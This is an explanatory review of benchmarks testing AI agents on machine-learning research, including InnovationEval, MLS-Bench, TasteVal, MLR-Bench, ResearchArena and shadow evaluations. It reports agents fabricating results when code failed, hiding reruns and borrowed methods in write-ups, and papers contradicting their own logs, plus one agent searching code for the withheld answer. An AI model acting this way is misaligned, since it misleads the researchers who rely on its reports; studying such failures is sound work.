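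ResearchGym (2026) is closer to a pure rediscovery test. Its developers took five papers that had won prominent places at major conferences, kept the data, baselines and scoring code, and removed each paper's own method. This gave 39 sub-tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the supplied baseline in only one of 15 runs, yet in one run it surpassed the method of a spotlight paper from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. (Presumably this was the same run, since a method that beats the paper's also beats the baseline.)

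One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%, so ResearchGym provides little evidence about how often GPT-5 can do this. Even a low rate could be useful. If every run had a one-in-15 chance, ten runs would give about an even chance of at least one success. The scoring program would identify that success, but such a program exists only where somebody has already decided what to measure.

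### Why a rediscovery test wears out

Contamination undermines rediscovery tests more than Kaggle contests. A model exposed to the winning Kaggle solution still has to build something that works, but one exposed to the withheld paper no longer has to come up with the method itself, which is what a rediscovery test is meant to measure.

A suitable paper must therefore be newer than the training data of every model in the test. That condition doesn't hold for long, because each new model is more likely to have been trained on the paper, along with the blog posts and follow-up work that explain it. The paper that Owen and Bye used dates from January 2026 and was no longer safe to use by October. Switching to a newer paper avoids this, but it also introduces a different problem of unknown difficulty, so the new scores can't simply continue the old trend.

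Unpublished papers, like the two that Kirgis and colleagues used, avoid the problem only until they become public, and their authors have to be willing to share them. A team can also keep its tasks private, as TasteVal's developer does (its results come below), but then other researchers can't inspect them. Lyu and colleagues instead give the agent the best existing method they could reproduce and ask it for a better one, so the agent gains nothing by recalling that method.

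All of these designs require disabling web search. This stops an agent from looking up the answer during the run, but not from using what the model learned in training.

Contamination can also be partial. A model may never have seen a paper but know several earlier ones with half of the same idea. Human researchers start from earlier work too, so this isn't cheating, but it means the agent may have only partly rediscovered the method. The agent's log can help settle doubtful cases. In one of Owen and Bye's runs, for example, the agent searched the starting code for the name of the method it was supposed to invent.

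### InnovationEval: the withheld method

Owen and Bye, at the research group Epoch AI, call their test InnovationEval. The withheld method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a *post-training* technique, meaning that it further trains a language model that has already learned to predict ordinary text.

SDPO addresses a weakness of ReTool, whose single reward gives every token in a failed attempt the same blame. Suppose a model's program reads past the end of a list and produces the error "index out of range". Ordinary reinforcement learning records only that the attempt failed. SDPO adds the error message to the model's input and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its failed program.

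With the message in its input, the model gives most tokens about the same probability as before, but the probability of the faulty one falls, say from 0.7 to 0.2. In simplified form, the training signal for each token is

log *p*(token | problem and feedback) − log *p*(token | problem).

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the attempt. The signal is log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 at the mistake and close to zero elsewhere. Training then moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards the predictions it made with the feedback. This is called "self-distillation" because the model serves as its own teacher.

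Toolformer's filter made a similar comparison to choose which tool calls to keep, whereas SDPO uses the difference to correct individual tokens. SDPO needs only tools and theory that were available in 2025, so it's reasonable to ask an agent to find it.

### What the agents achieved

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to beat a strong existing technique. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running eight graphics processors for about 16 days. The agents had no internet access and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis.

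GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, which would be an accuracy of 63.5% in the invented example above. But its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%, or an accuracy of 61.5% in the example. The lower figure is better because a team that accepts slower training could instead spend the extra time training with SDPO. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

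Both agents reported better results than these because of their nearly identical reruns. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described the agents' techniques at length, although the techniques had little effect. They barely acknowledged the existing work that the agents had drawn on, as their own reasoning showed.

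The write-ups were misleading without being directly untrue, which makes such an agent less useful than its score suggests. A reader has to check the logs and perhaps repeat the experiments before relying on a write-up, and if the technique doesn't work, that effort is wasted. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused, or behaving incoherently.

### Having the idea and carrying it out

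The contaminated models also let Owen and Bye test what happens when an agent doesn't have to come up with the idea itself.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 15% of SDPO's gain at similar running time |
| Fable 5 | none | no gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | apparently memorised | highest score of the agents, but below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | apparently memorised | began to implement SDPO, then abandoned it |
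| Fable 5 | given the paper's text | below SDPO |

GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score.

An agent that doesn't know SDPO has to both think of a comparable method and make it work, while an agent with the paper only has to make it work. Fable 5 fell short even with the paper, so a missing idea can't have been the only thing holding it back. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck. Coming up with ideas may well be another, since neither of the agents without the paper produced a comparable method.

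"Carrying out" also covers more than writing code. Fable 5.1 was apparently working from memory on a method that had already been shown to work. When such a method fails, a bug or a badly chosen setting is a much more likely cause than a bad idea, and a person would normally look for the mistake before giving up. Fable 5.1 may have remembered the details poorly, or the bug may have been hard to find. Still, deciding what a negative result means is part of research judgement, even when it comes up during engineering.

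This helps reconcile InnovationEval with the test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering unaided but failed at the research. Code can run without errors and still be a poor test of the idea behind it. An agent that produces running code may seem to be a competent engineer until somebody compares its result with a known correct one. InnovationEval makes this comparison, which is usually impossible in an open-ended project.

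This comparison lacks a human baseline. People also often struggle to reproduce published scores, because small settings matter and papers leave some of them out. To measure how much of the shortfall was due to the agent, we would need a competent human engineer to attempt the task with the same paper and compute budget of 3,000 GPU-hours.

### The limits of a single task

InnovationEval so far tests agents on only one paper, and Owen and Bye call its results early. SDPO may be unusually hard to find or unusually sensitive to its settings, so using a different paper could have produced a share of zero or 60%.

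Choosing a successful paper also sets a very high standard. Many groups were working on post-training at the time, and most did not discover SDPO. A test built on a published success compares one agent with the best of many human attempts, most of which nobody hears about. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access would probably have failed too. The result is good evidence that these agents couldn't match a notable recent advance on demand, but it isn't evidence that they were worse than the average researcher.

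The models did much better in another post-training experiment. Si and colleagues also tried *evolutionary search*, in which a language model proposes ideas, software tests them, and the results guide the next round of proposals. The search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline, a standard form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. On their other problem, training a small language model quickly, the search found a recipe that took 19.7 minutes, which also beat the baseline.

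The 21-point gain and the 15% of SDPO's gain measure different things. Si and colleagues measured progress from a standard baseline, so known improvements that the baseline lacked could account for much of the gain. Owen and Bye started from a strong baseline and set a notable paper's further gain over it as the target. Si and colleagues' search also tested many ideas in parallel and built on the ones that worked, which suits a model whose average idea is poor.

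### MLS-Bench: starting from the best known method

MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas, including language models, robotics and weather prediction, so it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one paper. In each task, the agent gets complete code for at least three strong human methods, including the best that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, and has to devise a new method that does better.

An agent may change only one component, such as the loss function or one kind of layer. Lyu and colleagues made the editable part of each program just wide enough to implement every established method for the problem. They then implemented those methods inside it and rejected any setup in which a method failed to reproduce its published performance. This rules out the common objection that the agent failed because the environment made good solutions impossible.

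Each method also has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, because a trick that helps a small network often does nothing for a larger one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 attempts by 18 models at a speed contest for training a small language model, and says it has no strong conviction that methods from such contests would scale. Full-size experiments would be too expensive for a benchmark, so when Lyu and colleagues shrink one, they check that the known methods still rank in their published order.

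The scoring is strict. For a measure with a known upper limit, let *f* be how far a method gets from the worst human method towards that limit, as a fraction, and let *f*\* be the same fraction for the best human method. The score is

100 · *f*^γ, where γ = log 0.5 / log *f*\*.

The worst human method therefore gets 0 points and the best gets 50. If the worst method has an accuracy of 60% and the best 90%, then *f*\* = 0.75 and γ is about 2.4. An agent with 85% accuracy gets 32 points, and one with 80% gets 19. The score for a task is the geometric mean over its settings, so scores of 60, 60 and 5 give about 26 instead of the ordinary average of 42. A method that does very well in two settings and badly in the third can therefore score lower than one that is decent in all three.

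In the main experiment, each agent had 20 actions, of which at most three could be tests.

| | First test | Final submission | Areas above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 2 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 1 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 0 of 12 |
| Best human methods | | 42.6 | |

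(The human score is below 50 because different human methods win on different measures and settings.)

All five models improved by similar amounts, between 6.7 and 8.4 points, from the first test to the final submission, so nearly all the difference between them was present in their first proposals. In optimization and theory, three of the five beat the human score of 41.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1. In the language models category, Gemini was ahead by 0.1 points, which is effectively a tie.

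An agent could have scored about 42.6 by submitting the best of the supplied methods unchanged. Every agent scored less than that on average, but the instructions were to develop something new. The comparison therefore shows that the agents' new methods were usually worse than the old ones, but it doesn't rule out that the agents could have reached the human level by copying. Most new ideas that human researchers try are also worse than the best existing method, but researchers don't publish those ideas, and they normally get more than three tests.

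### More attempts, more information, more freedom

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the tight budget explained the poor results. On some faster tasks, they let Gemini 3.1 Pro sample many independent proposals or run many more rounds of experiments. The best score often rose on the simpler tasks, but it soon levelled off. On a complicated deep-learning task, it never matched the best human method's score.

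Further experiments used an evolutionary search and a method that keeps training the model on its own experimental results. In both, the agent's scores held steady or improved in the two settings where it could see them, but fell in the third, where it couldn't. The search had fitted the method to the visible settings. This didn't happen in the main experiment, which had only three tests. There, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings shrank as most of the models revised their proposals, so a modest amount of revision produced real improvements.

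Giving the agents web search, detailed derivations from the original papers, or textbook background made little difference. The stronger models improved somewhat, but no more than they did from ordinary revision. If the models were failing because they didn't know enough, this extra information should have helped more.

The most revealing experiment gave the agents more freedom in how they used their compute. On five tasks about training language models, an agent normally gets three full runs with a 345-million-parameter model. Lyu and colleagues let the agent divide the compute budget for the first two runs among models of four sizes. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so the same budget would cover about 13 runs with the smallest model, which has 51 million parameters. An experienced researcher would want this option because it allows many small trials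 before a large one.

Four of the five agents did worse with it, including Claude Opus 4.6, which spent heavily. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it spent little. Small trials help only if the agent can judge which results will hold for the large model. Five tasks are too few to rank the models reliably, but the overall decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents only need more room to experiment.

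Experts who read the submissions mostly found parts of the supplied methods recombined and presented as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help. GPT-5.4 produced the most structurally different ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty, while Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards careful tuning. A lot of published machine-learning research also recombines known parts, so recombination alone isn't a failure. The missing explanations are more serious, because without them it's hard to say where else a method should work.

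Lyu and colleagues compared instructions to find a new method with instructions to optimize an existing one. The three weaker models did better when told to optimize, especially after several rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well under both. These results qualify the claim that models find tuning easier than invention. The difference may be shrinking as models improve, or the two strongest models may have been doing much the same thing whatever the instructions were.

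Recall could also be a shortcut on MLS-Bench. The benchmark includes the best method that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce in early 2026. The training data of a later model may describe a better one, and if the model submits that method, the scoring program will count it as an advance over the human state of the art. More such methods will appear as the benchmark ages.

### How fast the scores are rising

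The models in these experiments were soon out of date, and people usually respond to poor results by saying that the next models will do better. Owen and Bye partly agree, describing progress as "exceptionally fast" and writing that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures the trend with eight unpublished research tasks. It separates the choice of experiments from the coding by having the model under test design each experiment and interpret the result, while a second agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. The limit is 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

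The main measure is a *compute multiplier*. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% of the expert's compute. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier's 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the best expert, but how much better is uncertain.

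The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Doubling every three months is an eightfold increase over nine months. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only eight tasks and a short period. The confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which corresponds to a 3.5-fold to 39-fold increase over nine months.

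But the same models show no acceleration when measured by their final scores, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right, because adding compute usually brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of compute adds five points to an expert's score, a model whose multiplier rises eightfold gains only 15 points. The multiplier is more relevant to a company short of graphics processors, but the final score matters more for judging whether agents can reach results that people haven't, and it's rising much more slowly.

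A model can beat TasteVal's experts and still fail to match SDPO, because the standards are so different. TasteVal compares the model with the best of a few experts who worked for a few days on a problem they were given, while InnovationEval compares it with a successful published method. In TasteVal, the model also doesn't have to choose the problem or write the code, and coding may have caused some of the trouble in InnovationEval.

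Results for the newest models are still scarce. On November 19, 2026, a startup called Synthetic Sciences released FrontierML, a set of 25 open research problems, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust its parameters. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), an agent has 12 hours, access to H100 processors and a collection of papers and datasets. It can't see how its work will be scored, so it has to devise its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust it. It therefore can't use the test score to choose its best version, as agents in MLGym could.

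Claude Fable 5.2, released ten days earlier, had the highest average normalised score of the five models, at 0.523. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came next. No model reached Synthetic Sciences' threshold for high performance on any of the 25 problems. Synthetic Sciences is publishing 15 of the problems with complete records of the agents' work. Other researchers can use these to check the results, but later models can also learn from the problems and the many attempted solutions.

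AI companies have begun to compete on such tests. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that the launch tables for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both include MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task selection from MLS-Bench. It describes the leading scores as rising but still far from the maximum. Companies that advertise a score have a reason to train for it, which makes gains on that benchmark weaker evidence of general improvement.

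*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) objects more broadly that success on narrow tasks with easily checked results has encouraged speculation that AI research will soon be automated. The objection applies to every benchmark here, though less to FrontierML, where the agent has to work out how to measure its own progress.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. InnovationEval is a small example of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol, but Owen and Bye think that Astra's score came mostly from its memory of the SDPO paper. If they are right, a plot of the scores by release date would overstate progress in inventing methods.

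## Agents that write whole papers, and how they are judged

Judging a research paper means deciding whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiments were sound and whether the conclusions follow. A program can't make these judgments the way it can score a Kaggle entry or a faster training script. The verdict on a paper written entirely by an agent therefore depends as much on the judge, and on what the judge can see, as on the agent.

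### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The AI Scientist is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers in Oxford and Vancouver. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe it in the journal *Nature*. It takes existing language models through four phases:

1. A model proposes research ideas within a field that a person has named, each with a rationale and a plan of experiments. It then searches the literature and drops ideas that look too much like published work. (Lu and colleagues cite *Toolformer* for giving a model such search tools.)
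2. A model writes the code, and the software runs it and plots the results. In one version of the system, people supply a working program to start from. In the other, the model writes everything from scratch.
3. A model fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches the literature again for works to cite.
4. The Automated Reviewer, another language model, writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision.

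In the from-scratch version, the experiments form a tree in which each node is a program and its results. The software extends several nodes at once. Sometimes it picks a program that crashed and has a model debug it. Otherwise it picks one that another model considers promising and has it refined. The search has four stages: getting a prototype to run, tuning hyperparameters, running the main experiments, and running *ablations*, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributed. After each stage, a model chooses the program that the next stage starts from. One paper takes between several hours and a little over 15 hours.

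This is a real research loop, because each result affects which experiment comes next. It also covers work that MLGym left out, such as surveying the literature, choosing a measure of success and isolating the cause of an improvement. But language models make all of these judgements, so an early misjudgement can carry through to the finished paper.

### One acceptance out of three

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by the from-scratch version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a lower standard for acceptance. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collected deep learning ideas that had failed to work. The organisers agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

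One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. It reported unexpected obstacles to a method for helping neural networks generalise. Reviewers rejected the other two, which dealt with mislabelled training data and the detection of crop pests, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for such work.

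Software can now turn a workshop's theme into a complete paper that human reviewers would accept, with no human edits to the ideas, code or text. But the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions and welcomed negative results, which suits a system whose ideas often fail. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32%. MLGym's Level 3 requires a contribution worthy of a top conference, so these papers fall short of it.

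The team also selected heavily, keeping the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the three final papers by checking that the topic fitted, that the code ran and did what the paper described, and that the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. That's true, but someone would still have had to pick out those three. The one-in-three success rate is for the system combined with expert selection, and the rate without selection is unknown and presumably lower.

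Three papers are also too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If each had only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 49% of the time. If each had the workshop's average chance of 70%, at most one would be accepted 22% of the time. The result is compatible with a system well below the average entrant and with one just as good.

### What a reviewer's verdict is worth

Peer review was a noisy measure well before machines wrote papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on only half of those, they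 disagree on 25 papers in total. NeurIPS also doesn't expect its reviewers to check every line.

The problem is worse when papers cost little to produce, because a developer can generate hundreds, submit them widely and announce only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues guarded against this suspicion by reporting all three of their submissions and stating that they had tried no other venue. Kirgis and colleagues also mention that Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Main proceedings are much harder to get into than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

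An automatic reviewer could at least read every paper a system produces. Lu and colleagues tested theirs on past ICLR submissions and found it comparable with human reviewers in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of ICLR's accepted papers that it accepted and the share of ICLR's rejected papers that it rejected.

| Reviewer | Accepts, of the accepted papers | Accepts, of the rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
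|---|---|---|---|
| A second NeurIPS committee (2021) | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, on ICLR 2025 papers | 83% | 52% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer was more lenient than the human committee, which makes it a poor filter for a system that can produce any number of weak papers. If 30 out of 100 papers deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would, at these rates, accept 25 of them and 36 of the other 70. Mistakes would then make up 59% of its acceptances, compared with 45% of the committee's.

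Lu and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer to score The AI Scientist's papers, and the scores rise with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. The trend may well be real, but how much of the gain is better research can't be determined from the scores, because the Automated Reviewer reads only the finished PDF and newer models also write better.

### Papers that don't match their experiments

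In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) turned the descriptions of 201 machine-learning workshops into research tasks and had language models produce ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. According to the abstract, coding agents frequently produce fabricated or invalid experimental results, "e.g., in 80% of the cases". A reader who sees only the finished paper therefore has good reason not to trust that the experiments took place.

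That figure comes from ten of the 201 tasks and one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten, the results relied on synthetic or placeholder data. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the model is now long out of date.

Typically, a program crashed or lacked something it needed, and the agent wrote code that generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the problem. These numbers then went into the paper as findings. The agent did this even when explicitly instructed not to make up results.

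Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers looked wrong. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, not the 0.65 in the paper. Chen and colleagues' automatic judge, a pair of language models that could also read the code, caught more. It gave the work 3.73 out of 10 for soundness, compared with 4.42 from the human reviewers.

This complicates the usual way of validating an automatic judge, which is to compare its scores with people's. Chen and colleagues report that the judge's scores differed from a human's by about as much as two humans' scores differed from each other, which is reassuring about the scale of the scores. But agreement with people who overlook fabrication is the wrong standard for a judge whose advantage is that it can detect it, because a judge that agreed with them perfectly would overlook it too.

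The judge's two models also disagreed, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet giving Claude Code's experiments much higher marks than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Claude Code was itself running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that model may have favoured work produced with it, or it may just give higher marks in general. Grading only one agent cannot show which explanation is right.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a larger comparison, using a setup called ResearchArena. Three coding agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, from computer vision to operating systems, for a total of 117. Each agent got short guidelines for every stage and did the rest itself, at a cost of about $9 per paper.

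The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that is given only the paper, scored all 117 papers on ICLR's ten-point scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Finally, Zhang and colleagues read the papers and compared them with the files.

| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Paper conflicts with code or logs | False references |
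|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The last two columns show the share of each agent's papers with at least one such problem. Some of these problems are fabrications, and others are lesser faults, such as a hyperparameter that differs between the paper and the code or a real reference with the wrong details. Kimi Code invented results and reported baselines that it had never run.

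From the paper alone, Claude Code looked as good as people. The Stanford tool gave human submissions to ICLR 2025 an average of 5.42, slightly below Claude Code's 5.45. But the same tool gave accepted human papers 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. With the spread that Zhang and colleagues report, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A score level with the human average on such a scale means very little. (ICLR's own reviewers separated the two groups by 1.52 points, but that comparison flatters them, because their scores helped to decide which papers got in.)

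Every agent's score fell when reviewers could see the code and logs, and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. The reviewers also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the files alone. A cleaner test would have the same reviewer score each paper with and without the code and logs. The manual inspection is stronger evidence, since anyone can check whether a number in a paper matches the log.

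Codex was the most accurate, but it planned fewer than half as many experiments per paper as Kimi Code and often presented its work as a pilot study. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of its papers too thin to support much of a conclusion, compared with 26% of Claude Code's and 82% of Kimi Code's. When Codex used faster hardware to repeat the eight fields that need graphics processors, its average score fell to 4.26. The team judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference.

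### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. They wanted graders who had already spent months on the question, whereas conference reviewers spend a few hours on a question they may never have studied.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines whether one can measure a language model's personality traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when new records differ from the examples it relies on. The task was to build an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The solution had to use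 something specific to this kind of model.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. They had open web access and graphics processors as well as the $3,000 of model use. The original limit was 120 hours, but the team extended it by 24 hours, to six days, because both agents had rated their own drafts as weak rejects. People stepped in two more times, to fix a fault in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

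The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Reviewers rated the research poorly, giving the Personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). They rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

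Both reviewers considered the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent's reviewer also thought one of its results was significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, but the agent found that training on only the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

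### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why projects that began well ended badly, and they describe five failure modes.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a higher count may show only that the model had learned the vocabulary.

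The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the PDF, and to three outside reviewing tools. These raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised, and the separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or found a stronger test of the same idea. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...".

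The agents also did not go back and start again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It never tried a seventh, and spent the remaining 100-plus hours building up a negative result that its own reviewer kept turning down.

The agents also used their resources poorly. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

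Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its prepaid credit for the best reviewing tool. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

These five failure modes overlap a good deal. For example, settling on a method after five hours shows poor judgement, wastes resources and departs from instructions. The people involved also disagree about the causes. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents formed a belief early and couldn't revise it. Engineers probably can't fix the five modes one at a time.

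Dishonesty wasn't among them. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, misreported or made up results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. This contrasts clearly with MLR-Bench and with the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval.

### Objections and replies

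With only two papers, an agent that succeeds half the time would fail on both in one case out of four. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to use more papers and newer models. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and the logs show how each project went wrong, so the evidence is stronger than two pass-or-fail results alone. But all five runs used the same two questions, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would succeed on other questions, especially ones that need less creativity.

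The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own work. In the Personas review, next to a remark marked as a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which a blind reviewer couldn't have thought. Several of the graders are also coauthors of the evaluation, and its core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose. They reply that the papers were unambiguously poor and that they have released the reviews and most of the other material for others to check. They withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the TabPFN question because it comes from a paper that was still private. Their reply is convincing on the verdict, since the page limit and the leap from a few failed signals to "impossible" don't depend on who is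 reading, but less so on the exact marks.

Before the experiment, three of the twelve collaborators expected that a stronger scaffold could fix a failure, and eight more thought it might. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context as a result. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the two papers were equally weak despite the difference in restarts. The run with more restarts did get the lower mark, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol is a better answer to the concern about the scaffold, because it used Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models, and most of the same problems came back. However, Kirgis and colleagues spent less effort adapting Codex and couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, so a better combination of model and scaffold may exist.

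The standard is also a problem, because the human papers took months and their training runs used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left budget unspent and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not to their number. This supports their diagnosis of what went wrong, but it doesn't show that a capable person would have done better in the same six days, because no person tried. The agents also had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative paper.

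### Conditions agreed before the papers exist

Shadow evaluations are hard to scale up because experts have to read every paper in depth. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) moved the experts' work to the beginning. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and set out what each follow-up would have to establish to succeed. The agents saw all of these conditions. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked the agents' papers, code and logs against each condition.

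Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honest-reporting part of the check. In 85 papers, some reported numbers contradicted the logs, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed.

Meeting every condition is a harsh standard. An agent that has a 95% chance of meeting each of 40 conditions will meet all of them only 13% of the time. Some conditions also concern record-keeping, such as a timestamped plan, and 128 papers had inadequate files or records. But 83 papers missed scientific targets that the scientists had set, which better record-keeping would not fix.

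The newest models reported their work far more accurately. GPT-6 Astra passed the whole honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. Numbers contradicted the logs in 14 of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers, but in only five by its successor, Opus 5.5, and none by GPT-6 Astra. Astra graded its own papers, so its lead would be more convincing if a judge from another company confirmed it. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 doesn't have this problem, because neither model graded its own papers.

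Claude Opus 4.8 failed the honesty check on all 15 papers here, and 12 of them had numbers that contradicted the logs. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no misreporting in the model's two papers. Two things may explain part of the difference, though nobody has tested either. Kirgis and colleagues had told their main agent to double-check its subagents, and a judge that works through a list of conditions may catch small discrepancies that people miss in six days of logs.

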